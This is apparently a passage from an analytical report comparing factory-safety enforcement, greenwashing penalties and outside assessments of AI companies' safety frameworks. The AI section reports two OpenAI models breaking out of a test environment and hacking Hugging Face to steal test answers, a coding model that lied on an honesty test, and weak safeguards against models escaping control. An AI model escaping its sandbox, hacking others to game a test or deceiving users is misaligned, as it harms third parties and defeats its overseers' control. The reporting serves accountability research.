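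A brand that signed the Accord had to disclose which Bangladeshi factories it used. Engineers who worked for the Accord, not for the brand or the factory, then inspected each factory's wiring, fire protection and structure. They listed the repairs needed, set deadlines and came back to check the work. The Accord published each factory's progress on its website and named the suppliers that would not comply, as Just Style describes. Signatories had to pay prices that let factories afford the repairs.

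If a factory refused to make repairs, the Accord sent warnings and eventually declared it ineligible, which required every signatory to stop buying from it. This penalty was far larger than any one brand could impose. A supplier that failed Gap's audit might replace the lost orders with orders from H&M, but one that the Accord dropped lost some 200 possible customers at once.

The unions could also take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises, and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award. In 2016 they brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, arguing that the brands had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. The unions agreed not to name either brand, so the cases penalized companies without exposing them.

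FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reports that by November 2017, four and a half years after the collapse, the factories had completed 80 percent of the repairs. About 95 percent of the factories had removed lockable gates, which can trap workers in a fire. But only 120 of more than 1,600 factories had finished every repair from their first inspection. The completion rate also counts minor and serious repairs equally, so a factory with ten faults that put up nine exit signs but left a cracked column would score 90 percent.

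### The voluntary Alliance

Gap and Walmart refused to sign the Accord, although campaigners pressed them hard. Instead, they and other North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories and required its members to stop buying from those that would not make repairs, but unions could not take its members to arbitration.

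When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs. That is at least as good as the Accord's record at the time, though each organisation counted its own repairs. The result counts against the view that the Accord worked mainly because unions could enforce it against brands. The two programmes were much alike for a factory owner, since both sent engineers and could take away orders.

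The Alliance may still have owed some of its success to the Accord. Its members had publicly rejected the stricter Accord and knew campaigners would compare the results. Some factories supplied brands in both groups, so they had to satisfy the Accord's engineers anyway. A voluntary programme might have done less without the Accord alongside it, but there is no way to observe this.

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) provides one very good test of the Alliance's enforcement. Bangladeshi law required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but the government rarely enforced it. Of 84 factories that supplied Alliance members, 41 were chosen at random, and the Alliance began enforcing the law at those first. Random selection avoided systematic differences between the two groups, which are a problem in most of the research on Responsible Care.

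Enforcement clearly improved compliance with the law. According to Boudreau's summary, it also brought a "small but statistically significant" improvement in indicators of factory safety, without reducing wages, employment or productivity. The gains came from better-managed factories. Where management was poor, neither compliance nor safety improved, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Short and Toffel's research on American polluters did not establish whether repeat offenders were unwilling or unable to comply, but in Bangladesh, inability seems to explain a good part of the failure to comply.

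### Wages after Rana Plaza

Safer buildings cost money, and someone has to pay for them. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, asked what all the changes after Rana Plaza did for garment workers across the country. Those changes included a higher minimum wage and the audits, but buyers also became more reluctant to let their suppliers subcontract to small factories. Bossavie and colleagues used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey and a method called synthetic control. It combines other industries, giving each a weight, into an artificial garment industry that moved like the real one before 2013. The gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect:

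effect = garment workers' outcome after 2013 − outcome in the weighted mix of other industries

Working conditions improved. Bossavie and colleagues report that women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and so did their chance of having a formal contract. One possible explanation is that brands did not raise the prices they paid factories enough to cover the repairs, so factories saved on labour. The study's method can't confirm this because it measures the combined effect of everything that happened to the industry after 2013, including the Accord and the Alliance.

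Pay rose in the Indonesian campaigns, by contrast, but there is little evidence on safety. In both countries, the improvements were mostly on the issues outsiders were watching. Problems that a campaign leaves out may even get worse, because the factory has to fund the improvements and may do so by cutting other spending.

### The Accord in 2026

Factory owners challenged the Accord in Bangladesh's courts, and in June 2020 it handed its inspections to the new RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council. Brands and unions run the council together with the Bangladeshi garment industry, so factory owners now have a say in how they are inspected. When the Accord left, more than 1,000 factories were behind schedule on safety repairs. More than a year and a half later, 1,039 still had not finished them, according to The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left*, although the pandemic had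 also delayed inspections.

In June 2026, the RMG Sustainability Council covered 1,773 factories. Its engineers had confirmed repairs for 81 percent of more than 156,000 fire, electrical and structural safety faults, leaving nearly 30,000 without a confirmed repair, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Comparing this rate with the 2017 rate, which was one percentage point lower, is unfair to the council because new factories have joined, engineers found more than 60,000 of the faults on later visits, and the calculation method changed in January 2026.

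The Accord did not originally cover boilers, and in 2017 one exploded and killed workers at Multifabs, a factory that had finished nearly all the repairs the Accord required. The council now inspects boilers. Factories report that 73 percent of the boiler repairs are done, but the council has confirmed only 13 percent, partly because regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025. It also found critical defects in 641 boilers, and by June 2026 factories had repaired 51 percent of these and shut down the rest, temporarily or for good. Inspectors who can have a dangerous boiler shut down can protect workers before it is repaired. On December 3, 2026, a boiler explosion injured nine workers at a garment factory in Gazipur, near Dhaka. Xinhua's *9 injured in Bangladesh factory boiler explosion* (2026) did not name the factory, so it is unclear whether the council covered it.

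The agreement covers only factories that signatory brands use, which leaves out many workers. In October 2025, a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people behind locked exits. Neither business was on a signatory's list of suppliers, according to the International Accord's *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims*. If brands stop buying from small subcontractors to avoid risk, more workers may end up in workplaces like these, which the agreement doesn't cover.

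A clean inspection doesn't remove every danger either. On September 20, 2026, gas cylinders exploded in the compound of Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, outside Dhaka, and killed at least nine people. The council's engineers thought a spark from an electric supply line might have ignited the gas. Campaigners list C&A, Gap and Zara among the customers of the factory's owner. Global May Day's *Call for Solidarity* (2026) asks those brands to support an independent investigation and a higher minimum wage.

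The Accord doesn't set wages. *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a government board raised the monthly minimum wage for garment workers by 36 percent in November 2026, to 17,000 taka ($136). Workers had demanded 35,000 taka. The Accord had planned to extend its safety complaints procedure to unpaid wages and overtime, but had put the expansion on hold by February 2026.

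In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that a record 300 brands had signed the wider agreement, which now includes Pakistan. That agreement renews automatically for another three years, but the Bangladesh agreement under it runs only to December 31, 2026. In April brands and unions were preparing to negotiate an extension. Atle Høie, IndustriALL's general secretary, wondered whether the brands would commit to a stronger Accord or use the talks "to water it down".

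## Did greenwashing penalties change conduct or only claims?

The Bangladesh Accord could make a factory owner remove a lockable gate. A court in a greenwashing case can rarely order a company to change how it operates, because the offence is making a false claim. For example, a retirement fund may lawfully own shares in a coal mine as long as it doesn't tell savers otherwise.

Australia had no specific greenwashing statute when its main cases came to court. Regulators relied instead on general bans on misleading statements, as the judge explained in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024). Similarly, German prosecutors said that a company's public statements "must not go beyond what can actually be implemented," as quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *Historically high ESG-fine in Germany for 'greenwashing'*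 (2025).

A company can close the gap between its claims and its conduct by doing more or by claiming less, and claiming less is usually much cheaper. It can also lawfully say nothing, unless another rule requires disclosure. In the four-cost model, a greenwashing penalty raises the cost of keeping a hollow claim but not the cost of withdrawing or rewriting it, so one would expect companies to edit the claims on their websites.

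### DWS

DWS is a German asset manager, majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. In its 2020 annual report, it said it factored ESG criteria into investment decisions on €459 billion, more than half of the money it managed, according to *Overhyped green status is no longer a risk-free sales tool*. In August 2021, Desiree Fixler, its former chief sustainability officer, said publicly that this was misleading. DWS replied that it had always reported these "ESG integrated" assets separately from its dedicated ESG funds.

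The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the American subsidiary and published its evidence in *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023). From 2018 the firm had a policy that required analysts to consider ESG risks in their research, and from January 2019 it showed the policy to clients on its website. Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of it. The team in charge of it was at first one employee in Frankfurt. The template for research notes had no required field for the ESG factors an analyst had considered, just as the shift forms at Massey's mine had no line for rock dust.

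The marketing was more confident. In December 2019 the firm paid a trade magazine to publish an interview in which an executive said every investment team used its ESG ratings tool. The firm's reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the magazine printed the original and nobody at the firm noticed.

In late 2020 DWS staff checked a sample of that year's research notes. Only about 54 percent of the notes on shares and 21 percent of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. The firm left the policy on its website and kept describing its research to prospective clients in the same way.

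Conduct did eventually change. In September 2021 DWS added a compulsory ESG section to the template, and a month later it clarified which supervisors had to check the notes. It later added training and quality checks. These changes began a month or two after Fixler went public and two years before the SEC imposed its $19 million penalty in September 2023. The penalty can't have caused them, though the prospect of one may have. DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* describes the SEC's examination as lasting two years, so the examination began at about the time the template changed. Staff had also been working on the problem since early 2020, and we can't tell from this case how much they would have achieved without Fixler.

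DWS also argued that the SEC had found poor documentation, not analysts who ignored ESG. That is fair, since an analyst whose note doesn't mention climate risk may have considered it and thought it unimportant. But the same reasoning weakens the evidence of reform, because a compulsory section shows only that analysts now write something down. Managers of "ESG integrated" funds also kept their discretion over ESG outcomes, as a Morningstar analyst pointed out in *DWS is in Deep Doo-Doo Over Greenwashing* (Schiffler, 2022), so they could have followed the policy perfectly and bought the same shares.

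DWS had dropped the "ESG integrated" label from its annual report by June 2022, but Frankfurt prosecutors found that the firm still misled investors until 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank’s asset manager fined €25mn over greenwashing scandal* (2025). The prosecutors had raided its offices in May 2022, and its chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, left soon afterwards. He also faced other allegations, including one about his use of a private email account, so he may not have left only because of the greenwashing case.

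The prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in April 2025. The company had made a pre-tax profit of €951 million on record revenue in 2024 (DWS, 2025), so the fine equaled less than ten days' profit. DWS had already set the money aside, and the payment did not affect its results for the quarter. Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025) reports that the allegations and investigations had also hurt its share price. For the managers, the raid and the loss of a chief executive were probably worse than either fine.

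### Three Australian funds

Mercer runs one of Australia's largest retirement funds. From November 2021 it told savers in a video that its seven "Sustainable Plus" options "will not invest in alcohol, gambling and carbon intensive fossil fuels like thermal coal." Six of the seven together held shares in 15 fossil fuel, 15 alcohol and 19 gambling companies. Mercer's own rules allowed this because some exclusions applied only to companies that earned more than a set share of revenue from the activity, and some of the money went through outside schemes that the exclusions didn't cover. Many of the holdings were tiny, worth tens or hundreds of dollars.

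In July 2022 the campaign group Market Forces reported that one of Mercer's investment options had 7.45 percent of its listed shares in companies expanding fossil fuel production, compared with an average of 6.26 percent for the ordinary default funds it had analysed. According to the Federal Court of Australia, Mercer responded within a day by deleting the words "carbon intensive fossil fuels like thermal coal" from one web page. It left the claims about alcohol and gambling on that page, and until March 2023 it kept a promise to exclude fossil fuels on a second page.

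That September, a jump in the coal price pushed the mining company BHP over Mercer's limit of 5 percent of revenue from thermal coal. Mercer's board granted an exception that let one of the funds keep BHP for up to 12 months. So Mercer shortened its claim when an outsider exposed the gap, and suspended its own rule rather than make the sale it required. Mercer may have had a sensible reason not to sell BHP over a temporary price rise, but a saver who had read the website would not have expected the exception.

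Mercer admitted the breaches, and in August 2024 the court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million. The parties had agreed on separate amounts for four periods, and the largest, A$5 million, was for the seven months after the exposé. The court also made Mercer display a banner about its "false and misleading statements" on its sustainable investing page for six months.

In 2018 Vanguard's Australian arm launched an "ethically conscious" bond fund and announced that it screened securities against ESG criteria. By February 2021 about 74 percent of the fund by value had not been screened, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024). The screen generally did not cover government bonds or securitised debt. A senior product manager had learned this before the launch from the company that ran the screening.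 In August 2018 an industry body that certifies ethical funds raised the same problem and recommended clearer disclosure. The manager still described the screening in an interview that December without mentioning this limit, and the judge found that Vanguard had made those public statements with reckless disregard for their accuracy.

The head of risk found out on February 15, 2021. Vanguard halted trading in the exchange-traded units that day, issued a corrected disclosure document two days later and reported itself to the regulator. The regulator asked for a penalty of A$21.6 million, Vanguard proposed A$9 million to A$11.25 million, and the judge set it at A$12.9 million.

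The penalty was more than 12 times the roughly A$1.03 million in revenue that the fund earned Vanguard from 2018 to 2020, and about half of the Australian company's net profit for 2022. The fund ran at a loss throughout. Vanguard told the court that it had since made improvements, including a disclosure team, annual training and a policy on when staff must review a document, but the old interview was still on YouTube in April 2024. The improvements changed how people work, but they concern the accuracy of documents. A bond fund with the same unscreened government debt and an honest description would be consistent with all of them.

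Vanguard's analyst found no material rise in withdrawals after the correction, and the company argued that the misstatements therefore hadn't mattered much to investors. The judge disagreed, because investors also consider tax and past performance when deciding whether to sell. Still, a company that expects its customers to stay has little reason to fear exposure unless a regulator acts on it.

In the third case, the fund members who were misled may end up paying the penalty. Active Super had invested in securities that it said its ESG screens eliminated or restricted. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which brought all three cases, reports in *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025) that the court ordered the fund's trustee to pay A$10.5 million in March 2025. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission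 v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2025), the judge considered whether to limit the penalty to protect the members. By then Active Super had merged with Vision Super, whose spokesman called the matter "historical" and said the old trustee remained responsible for paying, according to Insurance Journal's *Australian Pension Fund Fined A$10.5 Million for Greenwashing* (2025).

### TotalEnergies

Funds can change their holdings within weeks, but an oil company that promises carbon neutrality by 2050 would have to change its whole business, so it is a harder test of whether a court can change conduct.

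In May 2021 the French oil company TotalEnergies launched a large campaign promoting its ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and presenting itself as a major player in the energy transition. Three environmental groups sued in March 2022, and on October 23, 2025, a Paris court found that the company had misled consumers. Its website had led them to believe it could reach neutrality while increasing its oil and gas production, TerraDaily reports. Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) describes the ruling as the first to hold a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy.

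The ruling was much narrower than the headlines suggested. The court found three of the 44 communications that the groups challenged misleading, according to Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025). The main reason seems to be where the statements appeared. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) explains that the court treated claims on the website where households sign up for gas and electricity as commercial practices, but not statements about strategy on TotalEnergies' corporate website and social media, because those had no direct link to sales. That distinction could matter for any company that publishes its pledges on a corporate page and sells its products on a separate one.

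TotalEnergies had to pay €8,000 to each of the three groups and €15,000 towards their legal costs, a total of €39,000 (Insurance Journal, *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims*, 2025). The court did not fine the company for the misleading statements themselves. It ordered the company to remove them and link to the judgment for 180 days, with a penalty of up to €20,000 a day if it didn't. TotalEnergies did not appeal (Mongabay, *TotalEnergies Found Guilty of Greenwashing by Paris Court*, 2025). In the same month, it said it aimed to "ramp up production of gas" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Oil Firm TotalEnergies Made Misleading Green Statements, Court Rules*).

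The company could comply with the entire order by editing a website. It responded by dropping its false claim that neutrality was compatible with growing production. For a single case, this is very clear evidence that enforcement changed the company's claims rather than its conduct. The plaintiffs may have expected little more from a consumer law, though, and a court's public finding can help later cases.

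### Fund names and oil sands

Court cases are a poor sample, because regulators choose which companies to pursue. A new rule that applies to everyone on the same date gives a better comparison.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidelines on the names of investment funds, which have covered existing funds as well as new ones since May 2025. A fund with a word such as "ESG" or "sustainable" in its name should use at least 80 percent of its investments to meet the environmental or social aims it advertises. A fund with an environmental word in its name should also exclude companies whose share of revenue from coal or oil exceeds small set limits. Managers could therefore sell their shares in those companies or drop the word, and hundreds of funds changed their names.

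Looking only at the funds that still have green names would exaggerate the effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 equal-sized funds, all called "sustainable", 60 have 8 percent of their money in fossil fuel companies and 40 have 2 percent. The 60 drop the word from their names but keep their fossil fuel shares, while the other 40 keep the word and sell theirs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel share in funds called "sustainable" | 5.6% | 0% |
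| Fossil fuel share in all 100 original funds | 5.6% | 4.8% |

The original group of funds sold only a seventh of its fossil fuel holdings, but anyone looking only at fund names would conclude that sustainable funds had left fossil fuels entirely. A sound study has to follow the same funds through their name changes and compare them with funds that never had a green name. It also has to account for the fact that the funds with the least to sell are probably more likely to keep their green names.

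Even in this example some shares change hands, which is a bigger change in conduct than the Paris ruling produced. A green name attracts money, so a manager who gives it up loses that advantage. The penalties in the court cases imposed no similar loss on companies that stopped making green claims. Renaming the funds also benefits savers, who can now see what they are buying.

A Canadian law of June 2024 required companies that advertise the environmental benefits of their business to have proper evidence, based on an internationally recognised methodology. As the law took effect, the Pathways Alliance, a group of the largest oil-sands producers, removed the content from its website and social media, blaming uncertainty about what the law required. This first response changed only the group's claims, since oil-sands plants cannot be rebuilt in a few days.

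Some of what the alliance removed may have been true, since large penalties and an unclear standard give a company good reason to take down true statements along with doubtful ones. Critics of the law made this argument from the start. Environmental groups answered that a company with evidence for its claims had nothing to fear. Both sides could be partly right, and the deleted pages alone aren't enough to settle the dispute.

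### Saying less

Greenhushing is when a company keeps its environmental goals but stops talking about them. Much of the evidence that it is spreading comes from surveys in which managers say they publicise their climate goals less than before. These answers show that managers feel exposed, but they are weaker evidence of what companies publish, because a manager may be thinking of advertisements while the annual report stays the same length. Many of the surveys are also run by consultancies that sell communications advice.

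Measured disclosure is better evidence but harder to interpret. The TPI Centre found weaker climate disclosures at some large banks, which could reflect either greenhushing or lowered goals. To tell which, a researcher needs to examine a company's conduct as well as its statements. Even then, the cause may be political and have little to do with greenwashing law, as when American banks left their climate alliance.

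DWS is a counterexample because its claims became more modest after the SEC's penalty, but it did not go quiet. In March 2025, a year and a half after the penalty, it still advertised a "deep environmental, social and governance focus" in its results for 2024, and it published its first sustainability statement under the new European reporting standards. Companies that are legally required to report can no longer comply by staying silent.

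The harm from greenhushing depends on which statements companies remove. Savers are better off without Mercer's claim about coal. But if Christensen and colleagues are right that even an insincere promise gives employees and campaigners something to quote, then a company that deletes its promises also removes one way to press it to improve.

### The rules in late 2026

Since September 27, 2026, stricter EU rules on claims to consumers have banned vague terms such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent performance. They also ban claims that offsets make a product carbon neutral. A company that advertises a future goal must have a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. Had these rules applied in 2021, TotalEnergies would have had to either publish such a plan or leave its ambition out of its advertising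 to French households.

A second EU law, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have their environmental claims verified before using them. Simmons & Simmons still listed it among the coming rules in April 2025. Two months later the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final negotiations stalled.

In November 2025, Canada's government proposed partly weakening its rules by dropping the requirement for an internationally recognised methodology and stopping private groups from bringing cases under the new provisions. Companies would still have a general duty to have evidence for their claims. In the United States, the DWS case came from a period of active enforcement that has ended. When the SEC announced the penalty in *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), the head of its Climate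 and ESG Task Force said advisers must make their "actions conform to their words". The SEC disbanded the task force the following year. False green claims remain illegal under general bans on fraud and misleading statements, but companies have less reason to expect enforcement.

### What the penalties deterred

Australian judges have given the clearest account of what a penalty is for. Its purpose is deterrence, and it must be large enough that no company sees it as "an acceptable cost of doing business", a phrase the Federal Court of Australia took from earlier cases. The Vanguard figures show how this can work. Suppose a company believed that all of the fund's A$1.03 million in revenue to 2020 depended on the false claim, and expected a penalty of A$12.9 million if caught:

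break-even chance of a penalty = 1.03 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 8 percent

An exaggerated green claim isn't worth making if the chance of being caught is higher than 8 percent. Regulators probably catch far fewer than that, though nobody knows the true rate. A company also values its reputation beyond one fund's revenue, which raises both the gain from a false claim and the loss from exposure.

Critics have a stronger case on DWS, where the penalties were small compared with profits and came years after the conduct. The objection about fund members is also serious, because a penalty that savers pay does little to discourage the managers who wrote the advertisement. Penalising those managers directly would be more effective. But bigger or better-aimed penalties would still punish false statements, so they would make companies more careful about what they claim, and might make them say less.

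Two of these cases affected daily work. DWS changed how its analysts document their research, mostly before it paid anything, and Vanguard built a system for checking its disclosures after it found its own mistake. There is no good evidence that any of the penalties changed what a fund owned or how much oil and gas a company produced. The fund-name guidelines came closer to doing so because they set a condition for using a label that managers wanted to keep.

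## What outside assessments found in AI safety frameworks

Researchers who assess AI companies work mostly from what the companies publish, because outsiders can't see how carefully staff test a model before release or who has access to it beforehand. By contrast, when Mercer told savers that its funds avoided coal, anyone with a list of the holdings could check.

### Promises to the White House

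In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting the models' limits, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but nobody was responsible for checking that the companies followed through.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

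These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments was to disclose anything publicly. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret gets a zero. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for weight security, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

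A high score also can't show that the commitments changed what a company did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signers' business better. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its model can do, but companies would report that anyway to sell the model. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises publish a report six months later on what they did to keep each one, partly to show whether the promise made any difference.

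### The wording of the frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had published theirs and six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not when researchers at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

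In the March 2026 version of the study, Anthropic's framework scored 34 percent, OpenAI's 33 percent and Cohere's 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. These scores are low, but the standard is very demanding, since the nuclear industry had decades to develop its practices. A more useful figure is 51 percent, which a company could score by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve companies had already written for each criterion.

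But Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so they would underrate a company with good practices and a thin document, and overrate one with a strong document it doesn't follow. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent.

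The companies did best on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where nine of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. They did much worse on safeguards in case a model escapes human control, with a median score of 6 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments vaguer. Google DeepMind's earlier version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Vaguer wording makes a breach harder to prove, which lowers p in the four-cost model. A company's internal practice may still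 stay the same or improve.

xAI's thresholds are a clearer case of rewriting. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left the limits out. The company can fairly answer that a draft binds nobody. Still, the change removed a rule that an existing product would have failed.

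### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026. It used the companies' own documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weight as they chose.

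Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. The panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the highest grade in that area, but it marked several developers down for weakening their promises to pause.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: disclosure to end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: framework text | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, 2026 |
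|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | not scored | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83 and 33 percent don't show a decline, because the two studies used different measures. The companies' rankings are more informative. Meta ranked just ahead of Google DeepMind on the text of their frameworks, and Meta's framework commits more explicitly to monitoring models after release. The panel considered a wider range of evidence and put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

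The grades have weaknesses too. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves. Its framework grades use SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so they partly overlap with the results of Stelling and colleagues, although the institute's own panel did the grading. The institute also counts whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but a careful company could decline to do either. These are two of ten indicators in one of the six areas, so they probably affect the overall grade only slightly.

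If public grades push companies to improve, the grades should rise from one edition to the next. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in winter 2025, only Meta improved, from D to D+. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not change. No company did better than C+ in either edition.

These changes are weaker evidence about the companies' conduct than they seem. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, either of which could lower a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to the boundary between C and C+ that the institute lists it as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss, though this was also the first time xAI did not return the survey, so the panel had less information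 about it. The comparison shows no sign that the index has improved the industry as a whole, but half a year is a short time for that to happen.

### OpenAI's disputed safeguard

These scores don't show whether a company broke a particular rule. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of doing so with specific releases. The OpenAI case is the easiest to check because the rule and the company's explanation are public.

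On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. For large-scale use of a model with that rating inside the company, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards are meant to protect against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions.

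OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows that the company did not think it had met that standard. It was monitoring staff use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the report its framework calls for. In a note, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

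The critics' reading fits the framework's text better than OpenAI's. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears in the column that describes the risk. The adjacent column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. A reader could still reasonably think that safeguards against a risk are needed only when the risk is present. But elsewhere the framework already proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity rule would add very little.

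OpenAI also conceded that it had no robust test for this autonomy, and it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked it. According to the same system card, US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. This weakens OpenAI's conclusion, though it doesn't prove that the model could run an attack alone. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

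Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, which obliges developers to follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating. OpenAI also promised to make its intended meaning explicit in later versions of the framework, which would rewrite the rule to fit what the company had already done.

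Five months later, in July, two OpenAI models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the models apparently worked on their own for days. This made the argument about autonomy much harder to sustain. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, but promised a technical report.

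In August OpenAI announced major changes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's earlier monitoring had focused on the internal use and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now required monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as Sol. It had responded to exposure in February with a denial and a promise of clearer wording, and substantially improved its safeguards only after an accident.

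### Google's re-evaluation rule and xAI's honesty limit

The other two cases rest on the watchdog's account. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes an update that Google released on February 12, 2026, to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

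The group asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had run additional tests and that these showed Deep Think was safe to release. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, and the group inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

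Part of the gain in the puzzle score may come from the extra computation Deep Think spends on each answer, though an increase that large still looks material. But the rule, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to evaluate a model, and Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in Google's framework to publish the results. If Google ran the additional tests before launch, it may have kept its promise without anyone outside the company being able to tell. The documentation that followed could have been a correction or could have been due that week anyway.

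xAI had made a promise that was much easier to check. In August 2025, by Gallagher's account, its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models are honest under pressure. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The group replied that a coding model which acts on a user's computer may be more dangerous if it deceives people.

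The group presents this as a plain breach, which seems right on the facts it gives, since it mentions no exception for coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. That could mean the limit had begun to influence how xAI trained its models, or that xAI had trained the model to pass this particular test, as some Chinese factories learned to pass audits. A single score isn't enough to tell which.

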